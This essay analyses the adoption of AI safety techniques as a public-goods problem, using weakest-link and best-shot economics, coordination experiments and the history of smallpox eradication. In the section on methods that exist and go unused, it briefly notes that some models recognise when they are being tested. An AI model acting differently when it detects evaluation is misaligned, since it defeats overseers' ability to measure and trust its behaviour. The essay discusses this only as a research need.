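# AI safety as a two-stage public good, discovered once and adopted by every developer

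## Why one developer can find a safety technique but all must use it

An AI safety technique is a method that makes an AI system less likely to cause serious harm. Some techniques change how a model learns, for instance by keeping weapons research out of its training data. Others work after training, like a monitor that checks a model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A single company or university can invent such a technique. But it protects people only to the extent that the companies building powerful models use it, and one company that ignores it can cause a disaster for everybody. Economists have long studied similar problems, usually involving dikes, epidemics or pollution, as problems of supplying a public good.

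### Public goods and how contributions combine

A public good benefits everyone, and one party's use of it leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of disease as examples. It contrasts these with club goods, such as academic journals. Any number of people can read a journal, but its publisher can restrict access.

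A low risk of AI catastrophe is a public good by this definition, since nobody can exclude others from it. A safety technique is less clearly one. Applying it to one more model does not use it up, but its inventor can keep it secret, which makes it closer to a club good. Even a published technique may go unused. As Blomquist and colleagues explain, a company pays the whole cost of its own precautions but captures only part of the benefit, so each company has a reason to hope that the others will take precautions instead.

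How much of a public good everyone gets depends on the aggregation rule, the rule that turns separate contributions into one overall level. Economists traditionally used the sum. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside it, the maximum and the minimum. Take three developers who put 9, 4 and 2 units of effort into some safety good:

| Aggregation rule | Level everyone gets | Where one extra unit of effort helps |
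|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | Anywhere; the level rises to 16 |
| Maximum (best-shot good) | 9 | Only at the developer with 9; the level rises to 10 |
| Minimum (weakest-link good) | 2 | Only at the developer with 2; the level rises to 3 |

The last column shows why the rule matters in practice. A funder who mistakes a minimum for a maximum will give the extra unit to the strongest developer, which will change nothing.

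Hirshleifer expected the maximum to apply when a community seeks a single prize of overwhelming importance that any member might win. The minimum tends to apply when each member can in effect veto the total. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) repeats Hirshleifer's example of a circular island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of the dike. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

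### Discovery and adoption

A safety technique involves both kinds of problem. In the discovery stage, someone finds the technique and shows once that it works. The maximum is a good first approximation here, because failed attempts elsewhere don't reduce one laboratory's success. In the adoption stage, the technique spreads to the systems of every frontier developer, meaning every organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. This stage is better compared to a dike, which protects only as well as its lowest stretch. Smallpox vaccination went through the same two stages, and the disease was eradicated nearly two centuries after the discovery.

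Neither stage fits its rule perfectly. Arce and Sandler observe that strict maximum and minimum rules are uncommon in practice, and they describe a softer version of each. For discovery, they give the example of polio, where Salk and Sabin developed different vaccines and the second-best effort still brought benefits that the best one did not. They call such cases better-shot goods, in which the largest contribution has the greatest effect but smaller ones also help. A second safety technique could likewise serve as a backup if the first fails, or as a substitute for developers whose models the first does not suit.

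Blomquist and colleagues apply the three rules to AI safety. They use the sum, which they call "aggregate efforts", for the joint development of standards for safety assessment. They compare this to regulating chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which required both producing and consuming countries to take part. Broad participation matters partly because developers might otherwise move their work to places with looser regulation. The weakest-link rule applies to basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI. The model is disease surveillance, since an outbreak in one country can spread to any other. The single best shot covers breakthroughs, such as advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) or in making models robust. For these, they recommend concentrating resources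 on the key technical challenges while ensuring that the solutions can reach the whole world.

The authors sensibly match each of the three rules to a different part of the field and leave policymakers to select and combine them, but they do not connect the rules in sequence. A new robustness method belongs under "single best-shot" until a laboratory proves that it works, and under "weakest link" after that. The recommendation about worldwide distribution only partly addresses this change, because several developers may still not use a solution that is available to all of them. A government that treats robustness only as a best-shot problem could fund the breakthrough, see it published, and consider the job done even though some developers have not adopted the method.

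### Who has to adopt

The number of frontier developers has been growing. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the three major makers of proprietary models, with the maker of Grok not far behind. Gleave also listed the open-weight models Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The number of developers has grown even though single training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars and companies now keep far more of their methods secret.

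A year later the open-weight developers are close behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places in one widely used capability index and open models held the next four. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

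Gleave argues that a developer three months behind the leaders still needs the technique if its model has passed some absolute threshold of dangerous capability. A model that could help someone build a weapon in September is still dangerous in December, even if a rival has released a better one. On this view, more parties must adopt the technique as more models cross the threshold, though Gleave allows that the threshold may rise as society becomes better prepared.

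If a model's weights are public, other organisations can remove its safeguards. When Moonshot was preparing to publish the weights of its earlier Kimi K3, Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that other organisations would be able to host and modify the model themselves. Even if Moonshot adopted a safety technique in full, a version running on someone else's servers could lack it. Bengio and colleagues judge that careful filtering of the training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove from a model after release. The choice of technique therefore matters as well as the developer's willingness to use it.

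### Is adoption strictly weakest-link?

An example with invented numbers suggests that partial adoption usually improves safety. It would be worthless if everyone's safety exactly equaled that of the least careful developer, because four careful developers and one careless one would then leave everyone no safer than five careless ones would.

Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a technique cuts a developer's chance to 0.2%. The world avoids catastrophe that year only if all five developers do, so their separate chances of avoiding it multiply. Without the technique, the product is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 0.904, so the total risk is 9.6%. Each developer that adopts the technique changes one 0.98 in the product to 0.998.

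| Developers using the technique | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 7.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 1.0% |

When four of the five frontier developers adopt the technique, they achieve about four fifths of the risk reduction it can provide, so the strict label is wrong here. But a 2.8% risk remains, and about 2 percentage points of that, or roughly 70%, come from the holdout, the one developer that has not adopted the technique.

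Arce and Sandler call goods of this type weaker-link goods. The smallest contribution has the most effect, the second smallest has the next most, and so on. Multiplying the contributions produces this pattern. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) connects the minimum, the sum and the maximum through a general formula, and multiplication is one case of it. The three developers in the earlier table have efforts of 9, 4 and 2, which multiply to 72. One more unit of effort from the strongest developer raises the product to 80, one more from the middle developer to 90, and one more from the weakest to 108.

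One can fairly object to calling the catastrophe example weaker-link, because each new adopter lowers the total risk by nearly the same amount, between 1.7 and 1.8 points. For small risks, the total is nearly a plain sum as long as one only counts adopters. The weaker-link pattern appears when somebody has to decide where the next piece of work should go. Suppose four developers have adopted the technique, and another round of work could cut any one developer's risk tenfold. At a developer that already uses the technique, this would cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.02% and lower the world's total by about 0.18 points. At the holdout, it would lower the total by 1.8 points, ten times as much.

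The answer also depends on how dangerous a single careless developer is. If each developer's yearly risk without the technique rises from 2% to 60% and nothing else changes, the total risk is 99% with no adopters, still 60% with four, and 1% with five. The first adopter lowers the total by about 1.5 points and the last lowers it by 59. Adoption is then like the island's dike, so people who expect advanced AI to go wrong almost by default, unless its makers use a particular technique, should think in strict weakest-link terms. For people who see a modest risk at each company, weaker-link is the more accurate label, and persuading the first four developers is well worth the effort even if the fifth never adopts the technique.

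This arithmetic assumes that the five risks are independent and that the holdout's risk stays at 2%. But a hidden flaw in a technique that everyone shares could strike all five in the same year. The holdout might also become more dangerous as the others became safer, if it won customers from these more careful rivals and ran its systems on a larger scale as a result.

Misuse is different because the person causing the harm chooses the model. Someone refused by four models can go to a fifth, and if it complies, the four refusals have only delayed the harm. Discussing misuse in particular, Gleave says that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that two of the four frontier models tested withstood its attacks and two did not, although other developers were already using defences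 against every weakness it found. For misuse, overall safety is therefore close to that of the least safe model, but somewhat higher because some attackers give up or get caught while still trying the better-defended models.

### Methods that exist and go unused

FAR.AI's result concerns four models and one type of safeguard, while the *Singapore Consensus* covers the whole field. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from frontier developers, government safety institutes and universities, worked on the 2026 edition to agree on research priorities. Bengio and colleagues call for more research, but they also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents, and had known how to mitigate them, for years. Bengio and colleagues describe a gap between the state of the art and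 the state of practice, and they say that better methods will not close it unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and are more accountable when they don't.

This is the agreed judgement of experts, which is weaker evidence than a count of incidents sorted by cause. It carries some extra weight because the experts are researchers, who have little to gain from saying that a shortage of research may not be the main problem.

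Child safety is their clearest case. They say the science there is comparatively mature, and the binding constraint is "standardisation, adoption and safeguards that cannot be easily stripped out ...". Filters that remove abuse material from training data already exist, as do tools that detect or label AI-generated images, but companies still need to agree on common versions and install them. Bengio and colleagues trace part of the rise in AI-made sexual imagery to commercial providers without effective safeguards, which is a failure of adoption, and another part to open models. Making safeguards that survive when someone retrains a downloaded model is still largely a research problem, so some of the discovery stage remains even in this mature field.

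In other areas, progress is limited much more by discovery. Some models can now recognise that they are being tested, and the same experts want new kinds of evaluation that still work when this happens, but these must be developed before anyone can adopt them.

Developers adopt some safety techniques without any campaign to persuade them. Gleave's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. No law requires it, but everyone uses it because a developer that didn't would have a worse product. Gleave advises safety researchers to aim for techniques that are just as attractive. This advice doesn't help with a technique like filtering abuse images out of the training data, which is unlikely to win a company many customers.

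## How to work out whether discovery or adoption is holding protection back

Protection against a danger may be missing for different reasons. One company may find that filtering its training data would cost more than it would return. Another may be willing to pay for filtering only if its rivals do too. For some dangers, nobody has found a technique to adopt. The right remedy depends on the reason, and funding more research will waste money if the real problem is distrust among rivals. Public-goods theory helps here because it predicts how much each party will contribute voluntarily.

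### Incentives under each rule

Parties left to themselves tend to contribute too little to a public good. Hirshleifer showed that this shortage is smaller when protection depends on the smallest contribution than when it depends on the sum, and larger when it depends on the largest contribution. On the island with the dike, an inhabitant who builds a low wall gets flooded along with everyone else, so nobody can rely on the neighbours' work. When protection depends on the sum, someone who cuts back loses only a little protection and keeps all the money they would have spent. If the island needed only a single watchtower, each inhabitant would wait for somebody else to build it.

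In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applied the three rules to the reliability of computer systems. He found that under the minimum rule, identical parties can voluntarily reach the level that is best for the group, whatever its size. Under the sum rule, the voluntary total stays the same as the group grows, although the ideal total rises. If the parties differ, the minimum rule means that the one with the least to gain relative to its cost sets the level. Larger groups are then less reliable because they are more likely to include a very reluctant party.

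This is less encouraging for adoption among similar developers than it sounds, because low effort can also sustain itself under the minimum. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no party could do better by changing only its own choice. Cornes and Hartley prove that under the minimum every common level of effort is an equilibrium, from zero up to the level the least eager party would choose for everyone. For example, an inhabitant whose neighbours have all built one metre of dike gains nothing by adding a second metre.

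Everyone prefers the higher equilibria, and Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the highest, but Cornes and Hartley doubt this. They start with a weaker-link good, which has only one equilibrium, and track that equilibrium as they bring the good gradually closer to a strict weakest-link one. In a simple version of their example, everyone would be best off if each party spent half its income on the public good. In the equilibrium they arrive at, each of *n* parties spends only 1/(*n* + 1) of its income, which is a third for two parties, a sixth for five and an eleventh for ten. Bigger groups do worse because, as long as the lowest effort doesn't completely determine the common level, a party that adds a unit of effort by itself raises that level by only about 1/*n* of a unit.

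When the largest single contribution sets the level of a public good, Cornes and Hartley find that exactly one party contributes in each equilibrium, and the parties may disagree about which one it should be. In their example, two parties each have an income of 8, and a party's welfare is the income it keeps multiplied by the level of the public good. If the first party contributes 4 and the second contributes nothing, their welfare is 16 and 32. If the first party instead gives 4 to the second before anyone contributes, the second has 12 and contributes 6, and their welfare rises to 24 and 36. The gift makes both better off and settles which of them contributes. This is an argument for developers to jointly fund one safety research laboratory when each would otherwise wait for another to begin.

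### A two-stage game with five developers

The same developers often face both stages, and what they expect at the adoption stage affects whether they pay for discovery. Suppose five developers could discover a technique at a total cost of 20, and each could then adopt it at a cost of 4. Benefits follow the strict minimum, so each developer gains 10 if all five adopt, and nobody gains anything if even one does not. A developer deciding whether to fund the research has to predict what will happen once the technique exists, so the analysis starts with adoption and works backwards to discovery.

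A developer that expects the other four to adopt will join them, because it gains 6 by doing so. If it expects even one of them to refuse, it will refuse too, because it would lose 4 by adopting. Universal adoption is therefore an equilibrium, and so is no adoption. Partial adoption is not, because each adopter would be better off by 4 if it stopped.

In practice, a developer will be unsure whether the others will adopt. Suppose it thinks each of them will adopt with probability *p*, independently of the rest. All four others adopt with probability *p*⁴, so adopting is worth 10*p*⁴ − 4 on average. This breaks even when *p*⁴ is 0.4, so *p* must be at least about 80%. With ten developers there are nine others, and *p* must be at least about 90%.

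| Cost of adopting, when universal adoption is worth 10 | Confidence needed in each rival, five developers | Confidence needed in each rival, ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 77% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% |
| 8 | 95% | 98% |

A developer that is 75% sure that each of its four rivals will adopt should still refuse at a cost of 4, because if the rivals decide independently, the chance that all four adopt is only 32%. If all four are waiting for the same law, they will probably adopt together or not at all, and a 40% chance that the law passes is enough for the developer to adopt.

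At the discovery stage, if everyone expects universal adoption, no developer will pay for the research alone, because it costs 20 and each developer's net gain from adoption is only 6. The five developers together gain 30 from adoption, which leaves 10 after paying for the research. If they split the research bill equally, each pays 4 for discovery and 4 for adoption and ends up 2 ahead. If the research cost only 5, any one of them would be willing to pay for it, and they would only have to decide who.

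Doubts about adoption also make discovery less attractive. Suppose there is a probability *q* that all five developers will adopt the result, and otherwise none will. The group expects to gain 30*q* from research that costs 20, so the research is worth funding only if *q* is at least two thirds. If a laboratory cannot raise money for promising research, the underlying problem may be adoption, because its funders may doubt that anyone will use the result.

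One developer with a high adoption cost can stop all the others from adopting. Suppose the technique suits one developer's systems badly, so that adoption costs it 12. It would lose 2 by adopting even if all the others did, so it never will. The other four foresee this and don't adopt either, so the discovery is worthless even though the technique works. Universal adoption would still be good for the group, since total gains of 50 exceed total adoption costs of 28, and the other four could easily cover the holdout's loss of 2. Further research would help only if it lowered that developer's adoption cost or made the technique more valuable to it.

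### When each adopter helps a little

The strict minimum overstates the harm a single holdout can do, because partial adoption usually improves safety. Suppose instead that each adopter gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 2. Five adopters still produce 10 for each developer, so the group has just as much to gain. But a developer that adopts gives up 4 and gets 2 back, whatever the others do. If the other four adopt, it ends up with 6 by joining them and 8 by staying out. No adoption is therefore the only equilibrium, however much the developers trust each other.

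Climate economists have studied this problem closely, since a country that cuts its emissions helps all the others. Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, asked whether a treaty could achieve more by focusing on developing and adopting a new technology, and found that it generally could not. Barrett gave the technology a fixed adoption cost, as Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009) explain in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* Countries may well pay for the research, because each knows that the technology will not exist if it contributes less. But if adopting the technology costs a country more than it gains from its own use, it will adopt only as part of a treaty, and it would rather leave the treaty and benefit from the others' adoption for free.

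A treaty's members can gain very little from it. *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* (Barrett, 2010) considers machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In one simulation with 100 countries, members gain from using the machines only if the treaty has at least 80 members. Exactly 80 countries sign, because the treaty would collapse if one of them left, but an 81st would do better by staying out. Each member gains 5, while each of the 20 countries outside the treaty gains 800.

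Hoel and de Zeeuw replied that research can also make a technology cheaper to adopt. In their model, countries that spend a total of *M* on research lower the adoption cost to *c*(*M*). Each adopter gives a benefit of 1 to every country, so when all *N* countries adopt, each receives *N*. Adoption benefits therefore add up in this model, and one holdout does not destroy them. A country will adopt for its own sake once *c*(*M*) has fallen to 1. Call the research spending needed for this *M̄*, and suppose that the countries share it equally. Each then pays *M̄*/*N* for research and 1 for adoption, which leaves it with a net benefit of

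*N* − 1 − *M̄*/*N*.

This is at least zero if *M̄* is no more than *N*(*N* − 1), which is the condition for an equilibrium in which every country adopts. No country wants to cut its share of the research, because the adoption cost would then stay above 1 and no country would adopt.

Hoel and de Zeeuw give an example with 20 countries, where the adoption cost *c*(*M*) is 225 divided by research spending *M*. Spending 225 on research brings the adoption cost down to 1. That spending is well below the limit of 20 × 19 = 380, and each country ends up 7.75 ahead. If the countries could bind themselves to act together, each would end up 13.29 ahead by spending only 67 on research and adopting at a cost of about 3.4. But no country would voluntarily pay 3.4 for a benefit of 1. Spending more than three times the ideal amount on research gives the countries a technology that they all adopt without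 a treaty.

A treaty can still improve on this result. In the same example, the largest stable group has 16 members, who pay for a smaller research programme and adopt at a cost of 3.75. Each member gains 8.5 and each of the four outsiders gains 16. If a member left, the remaining 15 would do better to dissolve the group and return to the equilibrium, so the member that left would gain only 7.75 instead of 8.5. But the members must bind themselves before they do the research, because afterwards each would prefer not to pay the 3.75.

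Research of this kind would solve the five developers' problem if their benefits add up. Once it cut the adoption cost from 4 to just under 2, each would adopt regardless of the others. It would help less under the strict minimum. An adoption cost of 2 lowers the confidence a developer needs in each rival from 80% to 67%, but a developer that expects one refusal still loses by adopting. Hoel and de Zeeuw's result assumes identical countries, which excludes a holdout with unusually high costs. Their game also has an equilibrium in which no country pays for any research, so the countries still have to trust one another at the research stage.

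Which version fits AI depends on how dangerous one careless developer is. If each careless developer adds only a modest risk, every adopter helps about equally, and each developer is tempted to leave the work to others, much as countries are with climate change. If each adds a high risk, most of the benefit comes only when the last developer adopts. A developer may then have a reason to adopt only if it expects the others to, as on the island or in the eradication of a disease, which Barrett has modelled separately.

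The one exception to Barrett's pessimistic result was technologies with a network externality, which become more worthwhile to each user as more parties adopt them. A common format for labelling AI-generated images might be one, since a label is more useful when more companies' software can read it. If this effect is strong enough, countries want to join once enough others have, and free riding is no longer the obstacle. *Getting to Zero* (Barrett, 2022) therefore turns from national emission targets to worldwide technology and fuel standards for whole industries. But *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies* (Narita and Wagner) points out that the same effect makes each country less certain of what the others will do. For some technologies, expectations alone can then determine whether adoption spreads.

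### Experiments on trust and coordination

Theory does not settle which equilibrium people will reach, so economists have run experiments. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) had people contribute to a public good whose level was set by the sum, the minimum or the maximum of their contributions. Theory predicts the least free riding under the minimum and the most under the maximum, and the results strongly confirmed this when subjects took turns. When they contributed simultaneously by sealed bid, they only partly achieved the ideal result.

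Choosing in turn helps because developers no longer have to guess what the others will do. Varian shows that under the minimum rule, if parties choose one after another and each can see the earlier choices, only the best equilibrium survives. In the game with five developers, if the first four have adopted, the last gains 6 by joining them. The fourth can foresee this, so it adopts too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Choosing in turn works only if everyone can see the earlier choices and nobody can secretly reverse one. It also fails if a later developer has an adoption cost of 12.

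The best-known experiments used simultaneous choices. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil put students into groups of 14 to 16. Crawford (1991) describes the design in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and then received this many dollars:

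0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10. In most sessions the students learned only the group's lowest effort after each round. The experimenters also tried making effort free and having the same students play in pairs, with one group of three.

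| Who played together | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 students | $0.10 | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| The same groups, next | Free | 84% started at the highest effort and 96% reached it by the fifth round |
| The same groups, afterwards | $0.10 | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Fixed pairs | $0.10 | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
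| Pairs that changed every round | $0.10 | No clear trend |

The students clearly understood the game, since nearly all of them chose the highest effort when it was free. But even after experiencing full cooperation, they did not sustain it once the cost returned. On this evidence, if a temporary subsidy made a safety technique free, developers might adopt it only while the subsidy lasted.

The difference between groups and pairs fits the arithmetic of the five-developer game. For a student choosing only between 1 and 7, choosing 7 earns 60 cents more than choosing 1 if everyone else chooses 7, and 60 cents less if anyone else chooses 1. Choosing 7 therefore pays only if there is at least an even chance that all the others choose 7. The student needs to be 50% sure of one partner in a pair, but about 95% sure of each of the 14 others in a group of 15.

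Crawford attributes the results to learning. People see what happened in the last round and move towards whatever would have paid better. In a large group, a single low choice makes low effort the better-paid option for everyone, so people move away from high effort. In a simplified version with two effort levels and random pairs, high effort can persist despite some low choices, because it pays better as long as more than half the population chooses it.

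Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) point out that Van Huyck and colleagues based their conclusion on seven independent groups, but later researchers have repeated the result. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reviews several replications in which groups of 6 to 14 people with the same payoffs fell to the lowest effort. The low end of that range is about the number of leading AI developers.

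Yet Devetag and Ortmann conclude that such failures are probably the exception, inside and outside the laboratory. In the experiments they survey, people cooperated more when the best outcome paid more or when effort cost less. Playing more rounds also helped, though it did not bring everyone to the best outcome. In a two-player game with similar incentives, failure was common when the players could not talk and still significant when only one could send a message, but it disappeared when both could.

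Frontier developers resemble the more successful groups in that there are few of them, they can talk to one another, and they face the same choice repeatedly. But the experimenters told the students exactly what cooperation was worth and announced the lowest effort after every round. A developer has to guess the value of a safety technique and usually can't see what its rivals have filtered out of their training data. The experiments show convincingly that people who all want the same outcome can fail to reach it, but they are a poor guide to how often AI developers will fail.

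### Diagnosing a real technique

Someone trying to spread a technique should first check that it has been shown to work on a model close to the frontier, preferably in a test that another group has repeated. A method that works only on small models is still in the discovery stage. The next step is to compare the cost of the research with what one developer would gain from it. Outside funders can probably leave the work to industry if a single developer would earn the money back, but somebody has to pool the money if only developers as a group would. It also helps to ask reluctant funders whether they doubt the science or doubt that anyone will use it.

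If the technique exists, one can ask each developer whether it would adopt it if no rival had, and whether it would if every rival already had. The answers show whether adoption is in the developer's own interest and whether it depends on trusting rivals to adopt too.

| Adopts if no rival has | Adopts if every rival has | Likely obstacle | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Lack of information or skill | Publishing the method and helping developers install it |
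| No | Yes | Doubt about the rivals | Direct talks, visible commitments made in turn, a lower adoption cost |
| No | No | High private cost or free riding | Research that makes adoption cheaper, payment, a legal duty |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback belongs in the top row because it improves the product whatever rivals do. Filtering abuse images could belong in either of the other two rows. One developer might accept the cost if all its competitors bore it too, while another might refuse regardless. A developer could also answer yes and then no if it wanted the technique only to stand out from its rivals. In that case, persuading the rivals first would be a mistake.

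Based on the five-developer game, we can estimate roughly how confident a developer in the middle row must be that each rival will adopt. We divide its adoption cost by its gain from universal adoption, then take the root that matches the number of rivals. With a cost of 3, a gain of 10 and six rivals, the required confidence is the sixth root of 0.3, or about 82%. The next step is to ask the developer privately how likely it thinks each rival is to adopt. Public promises are weaker evidence, since a company that wants its rivals to move has a reason to overstate its own intentions. If the answers are around 60%, another paper proving that the technique works will probably change little, unless it also raises the developers' confidence in one another.

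These estimates treat a developer's gain as fixed. But in a race, a developer might gain more by holding out once its rivals have slowed down, so its answer about the second situation needs especially careful checking.

The order in which one approaches the developers also matters. Suppose four of them say they would adopt if every rival did, and the fifth says it would refuse regardless. If protection depends on all five, promises from the four will achieve little, because each is right to expect the fifth to refuse, so the work has to start with the fifth developer's costs of adopting. If each adopter makes the world somewhat safer by itself, the four may have reason to go ahead without the fifth, and one should also ask them whether they would.

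## How the smallpox vaccine went from one discovery to use in every country

In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner observed that cowpox, a mild infection people caught from cattle, protected them against smallpox, whose severe form killed about 30% of patients. He presented the evidence in 1798. Adoption took nearly all of the 179 years between then and the last natural case of smallpox, which occurred in Somalia in 1977.

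### A vaccine that could travel

According to *Smallpox* (Breman, 2021), two Englishmen, John Fewster and Benjamin Jesty, had noticed the effect before Jenner, by 1774, but nobody documented their observations or spread the news. Jenner wrote up the evidence, promoted it in letters and speeches, and vaccinated local people for free in a hut outside his home.

The vaccine was hard to transport. For much of the 19th century, vaccinators passed it from one person's arm to the next, and ships on long voyages carried groups of orphans to keep the chain of infections going. Some practitioners instead sent dried threads soaked in infected material, but the material lost strength on the way. Late in the century, producers began growing the virus on the skin of live cows, which gave them more vaccine. Heat could still ruin the liquid vaccine within days, and the tropics had almost no refrigeration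 until well into the 20th century.

Two later inventions solved most of this problem. In the 1950s, Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute worked out how to freeze-dry the vaccine on a commercial scale. The dried vaccine could withstand 37°C for more than a month, according to *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), an interview with D. A. Henderson, who led the World Health Organization's campaign. The second invention was the bifurcated needle, a sewing needle adapted to hold one drop of vaccine between two prongs. It used a quarter of the normal dose. A new vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes and then vaccinate 500 people a day, with a success rate above 95%. A thousand needles cost $5, according to Seymour's case study *Eradicating Smallpox*, and health workers could boil and reuse each one hundreds of times.

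The two inventions made the vaccine much cheaper to adopt, but no more protective than a fresh dose from a good laboratory. Hoel and de Zeeuw recommend a similar approach for climate technology. By the mid-1960s a vaccination in a developing country cost about 10 cents, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the campaign's official history (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988).

### Testing what each country was using

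When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign in 1967, nearly every country already had a vaccination programme. In India and in West and Central Africa, health workers had given more vaccinations than there were people, but smallpox was still widespread. One reason was that much of the vaccine did not work. The other was that vaccinators had quotas to fill. Seymour describes how they vaccinated some Indian schoolchildren many times and missed children who were not at school.

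The WHO first asked producers about the quality of their vaccine. Of the 59 laboratories that replied, 31 reported that their three most recent batches were all strong enough, and only 16 reported that their vaccine was stable after four weeks at 37°C. The WHO then had independent reference laboratories in Toronto and in Bilthoven, the Netherlands, test 39 batches from producers who planned to make freeze-dried vaccine, and 25 failed. Breman reports that in 1967 no more than 10% of the vaccine used in countries where smallpox circulated continuously met the WHO's requirements.

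Nobody had noticed because most producers judged their own work. Many governments licensed a vaccine based on the producer's own tests, and Fenner and colleagues found that the least competent producers were also the least careful testers. Some batches donated by well-established laboratories in rich countries failed too, though WHO staff had assumed these would not need testing. Laboratory directors often opposed outside testing and sometimes refused to send samples. The WHO could not force them to, so its senior staff had to appeal to higher officials in each government.

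The WHO also helped the laboratories that failed. It wrote a production manual, sent experts to teach the method and supplied a standard strain of virus to start from, while UNICEF provided freeze-drying machines. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* reports that within six years developing countries were making more than 80% of the freeze-dried vaccine of acceptable quality. Henderson later recalled that all vaccine met the standards by 1973, but the official history records that a few countries went on using vaccine they knew to be substandard.

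### From counting vaccinations to finding outbreaks

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in every country. Officials measured progress by the number of vaccinations, partly because health services reported perhaps only one in a hundred cases. The intensified campaign kept mass vaccination but measured success by the number of cases. It also added surveillance and containment, which meant finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it.

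Teams isolated the patient at or near home, supplied food and posted a guard day and night. They vaccinated everyone the patient had met since falling ill, and then everyone else within 5 kilometres. From 1974 the campaign aimed to discover 75% of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case and to begin containment within 48 hours of discovery. It also aimed to have no new cases more than 17 days after that.

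In India, reports passed through so many offices that they usually arrived too late, so the campaign sent 130,000 health workers to search every village, and eventually every house, in ten-day sweeps. The first sweeps found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India's last case occurred just over 18 months later. In Indonesia, search workers showed schoolchildren a picture of the rash and found that children between 8 and 12 knew which houses had smallpox.

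*Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (2019) recounts that many countries resisted the switch to surveillance and containment despite evidence that it was more efficient. Henderson nevertheless considered reliable vaccine and the better needle more important than surveillance. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had set up any surveillance and containment system.

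### The last countries, and proof that smallpox had gone

The number of endemic countries fell from 31 in 1967 to five in 1973: India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal and Ethiopia. A country that had eliminated smallpox could be reinfected while the disease persisted elsewhere. Bangladesh had been free of smallpox until refugees returned with it after the war of independence, and Botswana had an epidemic that began with cases from South Africa. In Ethiopia, teams used helicopters to reach outbreaks during a civil war. They contained the last one in August 1976, but by then refugees had carried the virus into Somalia, where officials refused to report cases until they had grown into epidemics.

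After the last case in October 1977, every country still had to be convinced that it could safely stop vaccinating. The WHO waited at least two years after a country's last known case and then sent an independent commission of scientists from several countries, including some of the strongest sceptics. In 1974, Indonesia's government let a visiting commission go anywhere, see any record and question anyone. Most other countries later did the same. In all, 22 commissions visited 63 countries.

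The commissions also had physical evidence. Smallpox scarred the face, so a lack of scars among young children showed that the disease had been absent during their lifetimes. National surveys in India in 1977 examined almost 272,000 preschool children and found no pockmarks. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980, and virtually all countries soon stopped routine vaccination. Stored virus was still a risk, as a laboratory in Birmingham had caused an outbreak in 1978. Governments cut the number of laboratories holding the virus from 76 to six by 1980, and later to two.

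### Why the last country may refuse

Barrett (2003), in *Global Disease Eradication*, built a model to ask when countries will finish such a campaign voluntarily. It starts with *R*₀, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. If a fraction *p* of the population is immune, a patient infects only (1 − *p*)*R*₀ people on average. To eliminate the disease within its borders, a country must bring this number down to one, so *p* must be at least

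*p*ᶜ = 1 − 1/*R*₀.

Polio has an *R*₀ of about 6, so its threshold is 83%. The *R*₀ of measles can be more than twice as high, and at 12 the threshold is 92%. The WHO's target of 80% would be enough for a disease with an *R*₀ of up to 5. The formula assumes that any two people are equally likely to meet. Containment could stop outbreaks with much less vaccine because it concentrated immunity among the people a patient was likely to infect.

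Eradication is a weakest-link good, because every country has to reach the threshold. Barrett asks whether the last country will want to do so once all the others have. In the model, a country's risk is a weighted average of infection at home and abroad. The weight on infection at home, α, is low for a disease that crosses borders easily.

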